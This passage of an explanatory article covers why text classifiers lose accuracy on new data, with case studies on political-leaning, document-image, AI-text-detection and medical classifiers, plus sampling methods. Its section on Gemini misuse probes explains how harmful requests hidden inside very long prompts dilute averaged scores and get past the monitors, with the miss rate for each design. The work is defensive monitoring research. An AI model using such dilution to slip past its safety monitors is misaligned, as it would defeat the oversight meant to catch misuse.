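The fall from 91% to 68% shows that modest users are harder to classify. It is a difference between two in-domain scores, since the classifier that scored 68% was trained on modest users. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (Volf and Simko, 2025) instead cites the result as a case of classifiers failing when applied to regular users.

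Cohen and Ruths also tested across groups, though their table doesn't mark which side is the training group. If each row is a training group, as is usual, the classifier trained on politicians got 66% on modest users, 2 points below the one trained on modest users. If each column is, it got 54%, a target drop of 14 points. On either reading, 23 points of the source drop come from the harder target. (Their text gives 11% for this test, which fits neither reading. A classifier that bad would be 89% accurate if one reversed its answers.)

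Even 68% accuracy is only eight points better than always guessing Democrat, because 60% of the modest users are Democrats. These users are also easier to classify than the general population. Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 random American users and kept only the roughly 3% whose party at least three of five crowd workers agreed on after reading a few of their political tweets. The classifier's accuracy on the rest is unknown because nobody can label them.

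### Political leaning in many datasets

Volf and Simko gathered 12 datasets of news articles, tweets, podcast descriptions and statements, and tested published classifiers on all of them. One classifier, which was trained on short statements written by GPT-4, had an F1 of 82 on those statements and 16 to 18 on five news datasets with three classes (left, centre and right). Giving every article the same label would result in an F1 of about 17.

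They then fine-tuned four language models, each on one three-class dataset at a time. The models averaged an F1 of 71 to 81 on the dataset they were trained on and 36 to 46 on the others. Training on many datasets helped. The next table shows the results of their largest model, DeBERTa V3 large, when each dataset was included in training and when it was left out.

| Dataset | F1, dataset in training | F1, dataset left out |
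|---|---|---|
| Political podcasts | 99.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4 political ideologies | 99.6 | 96.2 |
| Article bias prediction | 89.0 | 64.3 |
| BIGNEWSBLN (news) | 88.6 | 52.0 |
| CommonCrawl news | 88.9 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4 political bias | 86.9 | 46.0 |
| Qbias (news) | 57.9 | 42.3 |
| Mean of all ten tested | 87.2 | 66.2 |

The average target drop is 21 points. The true drop is probably larger, because Volf and Simko chose which saved version of each model to keep by its score on examples from the left-out dataset, a form of oracle selection.

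Two of the three largest drops, 37 and 43 points, are on news collections that label each article by its publisher's political rating. A classifier could do well on these collections by recognising a publisher's house style. Volf and Simko acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out.

### Document classifiers on newly gathered pages

RVL-CDIP is the standard benchmark for sorting scanned pages into 16 types, such as letter, invoice and résumé. All 400,000 pages come from an archive of tobacco lawsuits that ends in 2006. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers* (Larson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) tests classifiers on 1,002 pages of the same types from other industries, found on the web and in a repository of public records. Six models that scored 87% to 93% on the benchmark scored 56% to 79% on the new pages.

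Most of those models use only the page image. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, an audit of the benchmark, Larson and Leach (2026) added models that use the text. They also checked every label, found about 10.5% wrong, and retrained the models on corrected labels.

| Model | Input | Benchmark | New pages | Benchmark, labels corrected | New pages, labels corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Image | 90.9 | 66.6 | 94.3 | 78.1 |
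| DiT | Image | 92.8 | 71.2 | 95.9 | 86.9 |
| BERT | Text | 92.3 | 86.6 | 95.7 | 91.7 |
| RoBERTa | Text | 92.5 | 88.8 | 96.0 | 92.5 |
| LayoutLMv3 | Both | 94.8 | 83.7 | 97.5 | 97.2 |

The text models lose 4 to 6 points, while the image models lose more than 20, presumably because the wording of letters has changed less since 2006 than their appearance. With the original labels, LayoutLMv3 scores highest of the five models on the benchmark but lower than both text models on the new pages.

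Nearly all of LayoutLMv3's improvement on the new pages came from handwriting. It got 16% to 31% of the handwritten pages right when trained on the original labels, depending on the training run, and 93% when trained on corrected labels. Handwriting makes up 18% of the new pages but 6% of the benchmark. If it had made up 6% of the new pages too, LayoutLMv3's original drop would have been about 3 points instead of 11, by a rough calculation. The 18% reflects what the searchers happened to find, so neither the 3-point nor the 11-point drop predicts what a particular company would see in its own mail.

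The new pages also seem easier than the benchmark. SigLIP 2, an image model that never trained on RVL-CDIP, scored 54.0% on the benchmark and 93.1% on the new pages. Larson and colleagues looked for clear-cut examples, whereas the benchmark has odd conventions, such as filing business cards under résumés. The source drops in the table therefore probably understate how much accuracy the image models lose by training on tobacco documents.

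### OpenAI's detector

In January 2023, OpenAI released a classifier meant to recognise AI-written text. On a "challenge set" of English texts, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, according to the launch announcement quoted in The FPS Review's *OpenAI Shelves AI Classifier for “Low Rate of Accuracy”*. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI called the classifier very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and warned users not to base decisions mainly on it. OpenAI withdrew it later that year, citing its low accuracy.

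The detector's published error rates were already poor at launch, though people sometimes describe it as having failed only in real use. If a teacher checked 200 essays, 20 of them AI-written, the detector would at those rates flag about 5 of the 20 and about 16 of the 180 human-written ones, so about three in four accusations would be false. We can't tell from this case how far performance fell after release, because the error rates date from before the launch and a challenge set isn't a sample of what users submitted.

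### Long prompts in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in Google DeepMind's misuse monitors that an ordinary test set would have missed. The researchers trained small classifiers on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Like the classifiers that Fomin tested on public datasets, these need little extra compute, because the language model computes the activations anyway. The training prompts were short, but Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens.

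To imitate long prompts, Kramár and colleagues inserted harmful requests into large collections of code. They made harmless long prompts in much the same way, using ordinary coding requests. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 |
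| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 | 20.9 |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 |

A made-up example shows why averaging fails. Suppose each harmless token scores −1, each of the 100 tokens in an attack scores +20, and the system flags any prompt whose average is above zero. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is +1.1, so the system flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.998, almost the same as the −1 for harmless code.

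MultiMax instead uses the highest-scoring tokens, so no amount of harmless text can dilute an attack. But in 900,000 tokens of code, a few are likely to score high by accident, and the version in the table flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. Averaging the scores over every run of ten tokens and taking the highest average avoids both dilution and accidental high scores. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

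Kramár and colleagues combine the error rates into one number that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. By that measure, the attention classifier's error is 3.5% and the ten-token version's is 2.6%. These scores are close even though the attention classifier misses 88% of long attacks and the ten-token version misses 3%. The weighting suits a service where almost every user is harmless, but anyone using it should also publish the separate rates.

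No classifier did best on every kind of prompt, and the error bars are wide. The work informed the monitors Google put into Gemini, but its numbers come from constructed tests of shifts the team expected in production, so they don't measure how many real attacks the deployed monitors miss.

### Medical text

There is less evidence on clinical text. *Switching Contexts* (Marshall, Thayaparan and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2012 study by Ferrández and colleagues that compared medical taggers trained on the target dataset with taggers trained on another. The target drop is based on the same comparison. Switching datasets affected performance on some categories of tag more than others, and Ferrández and colleagues suspected that this was because the categories appeared at different frequencies in the other dataset's training data. However, tagging items within a record is a different task from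 classifying the whole record.

### Change over time

A classifier can also become less accurate over time even when its texts keep coming from the same source. The WILDS experiments found little of this decline in reviews, probably because the words people use to praise a product change little from year to year.

Political language probably goes out of date faster. When Cohen and Ruths collected their tweets in May 2012, #jobsact was among the ten hashtags that politicians used most. A classifier that relied on it would lose that clue once politicians stopped discussing the bill. But they collected all their data within five days, so it can't show how quickly accuracy falls. The new document pages don't isolate the effect of time either, because they also differ from the tobacco archive in industry and are mostly digital files instead of scans.

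To measure ageing, one can train a classifier on older text and another on an equal amount of recent text from the same source, then test both on the newest text. The difference between their scores is a target drop caused by age. Tracking one classifier's monthly score doesn't isolate ageing, because the score also changes with difficulty and prevalence.

Monthly scores are also noisy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% between two months, a team needs about 700 labelled texts from each month. It needs about 1,800 from each to detect a fall to 87%. A team that can label only 200 a month should pool several months before drawing conclusions.

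### What real traffic adds and what it lacks

A classifier's precision in use depends on the class shares in real traffic, which also contains inputs that benchmark designers did not anticipate, including some that belong to none of the classes. Larson and Leach collected 2,915 pages of this last kind, including sheet music and court filings, and tested whether low confidence would identify them. With a cut-off that kept 95% of the new pages of known types, the best of 13 trained models accepted 59.5% of the pages that fit no type. All of these accepted pages would be misfiled, and an accuracy computed only on pages of known types would not count those errors.

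Data from classifiers in use is often missing labels. If reviewers check only the text a classifier flags, they can measure its precision but not how much it misses. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses labels from a language model acting as judge and leaves unlabelled stretches of text out of both training and evaluation. If those stretches are unusually hard to judge, the published results will overstate performance on all the traffic.

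Wrong labels can also make a classifier look as if it is failing. Volf and Simko tested a published model that decides whether a text is about politics. It did well on every dataset except CommonCrawl news, where it classified only 33% of the articles as political although the dataset's label implied that all of them were. When they read the articles it had rejected, they found that most were not about politics. It is worth taking an hour to read fifty errors before retraining a model.

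Real use also lacks controls. Accuracy might fall in a month when the product gained new users, the moderators got new guidelines and an election took place. The score alone can't separate those possible causes. Separating them takes the grids, relabelling and other controlled comparisons described earlier.

### Labelling a random sample

The most reliable check is to draw texts at random from the traffic and label them under the policy that the classifier has to enforce. For an accuracy p measured on n texts, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy this gives:

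| Texts labelled | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 |
| 200 | ±5.5 |
| 400 | ±3.9 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 |

Two hundred texts are enough to find that a classifier advertised at 95% is really at about 80%, but not to choose between two classifiers a couple of points apart.

A small test set can't measure a low false positive rate precisely. A classifier with a 1% false positive rate flags two of 200 harmless texts on average, but has a 13% chance of flagging none. Even flagging none of 300 shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. Measuring a 1% rate to within 0.3 percentage points takes about 4,200 harmless texts, though these are easy to find in most traffic.

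Recall on a rare class is harder to measure. At the 0.7% prevalence of the hateful tweets in *HateDay*, a random sample of 1,000 contains about seven positives, and collecting 100 positives means labelling about 14,000 tweets. It is cheaper to sample flagged and unflagged texts separately. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of 100,000 posts:

1. Moderators label 200 flagged posts and find that 120 are hateful. Precision is 60%, so the filter has caught about 600 hateful posts.
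2. They label 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged posts and find three hateful ones. That suggests about 297 missed posts.
3. Estimated recall is 600/(600 + 297), or 67%.

A count of three missed posts is consistent with a true average from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the filter may have missed between 60 and 870 posts, and recall could be between 41% and 91%. Labelling more flagged posts would hardly narrow this range. It is better to label more unflagged posts, especially those that scored just below the threshold, and to weight each group by its share of the traffic.

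### Estimating the drop without labels

When a team can't label anything yet, it can try to estimate the drop from unlabelled text. Elsahar and Gallé compared three kinds of measurement:

- Domain-classifier distance: how well a second classifier can tell source texts from target texts, which is the idea behind the H-divergence.
- Confidence: how much the average probability of the predicted class falls between source and target.
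- Reverse classification: the classifier labels the target texts, a new classifier learns from those labels, and one measures how much worse the new one does on labelled source text.

To turn any of these measurements into a predicted drop in accuracy, the researchers fit a straight line relating it to the known drops on other labelled domains, then read off the value for the new domain. Three labelled domains were enough for acceptable predictions.

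They tested this on sentiment in 23 domains (21 kinds of Amazon product, Yelp and IMDb), giving 506 shifts from one domain to another. Predictions that always used the average drop were off by 5.2 points on average. They then repeated the experiment after adding a meaningless tag to the start of every text to identify its domain.

| Measurement | Mean error, in points | Largest error | Mean error with the tag |
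|---|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier on the text | 2.5 | 8.2 | 4.4 |
| Domain classifier on the model's last hidden layer | 2.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Confidence | 2.9 | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| Confidence after calibration | 2.7 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| Reverse classification | 2.9 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

An estimate with an error of 2 or 3 points is useful when actual drops vary widely. In part-of-speech tagging, where drops varied little, the best measurement had an error of 0.9 points, compared with 1.1 for guessing the average, and that improvement hardly justifies the effort.

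With the tag added, the domain classifier separated every pair of domains perfectly, so it could no longer show which pairs were further apart. Using the hidden layer instead didn't help unless the model was deep enough to learn to ignore the tag. Confidence remained a much more useful measure. Real text contains many similar tags, including email footers, hashtags and the quirks of a particular web form.

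Confidence can be much higher than accuracy, though. In Larson and Leach's audit, five image models were right on 62% to 67% of the new document pages, with an average confidence of 0.88 to 0.93. Confidence can't exceed 1, so it could have fallen by at most 12 points from the benchmark to the new pages, while accuracy fell by at least 24. A line fitted on other domains could correct for this only if the models were similarly overconfident there. BERT and RoBERTa were also overconfident, by about 11 and 9 points.

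A domain classifier can't detect a change in what the labels mean, and neither can confidence scores or reverse classification. A classifier can stay just as confident when a new forum defines hate differently. In reverse classification, the new classifier learns the old definition from the old classifier's labels, so it still does well on the old data. Elsahar and Gallé didn't have this problem because they used star ratings with the same cut-off in every domain.

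Later work gives little reason to expect more. Marshall and colleagues proposed simpler estimators, such as the share of the target's vocabulary that is missing from the source, but tested them on only a handful of datasets. In the image experiments in *ODP-Bench*, such predictors did poorly on natural shifts. A team can still compute confidence every day with little effort and label a fresh sample when it changes. The team should also label a sample from time to time when confidence is stable, because a new definition of the label may not affect it.
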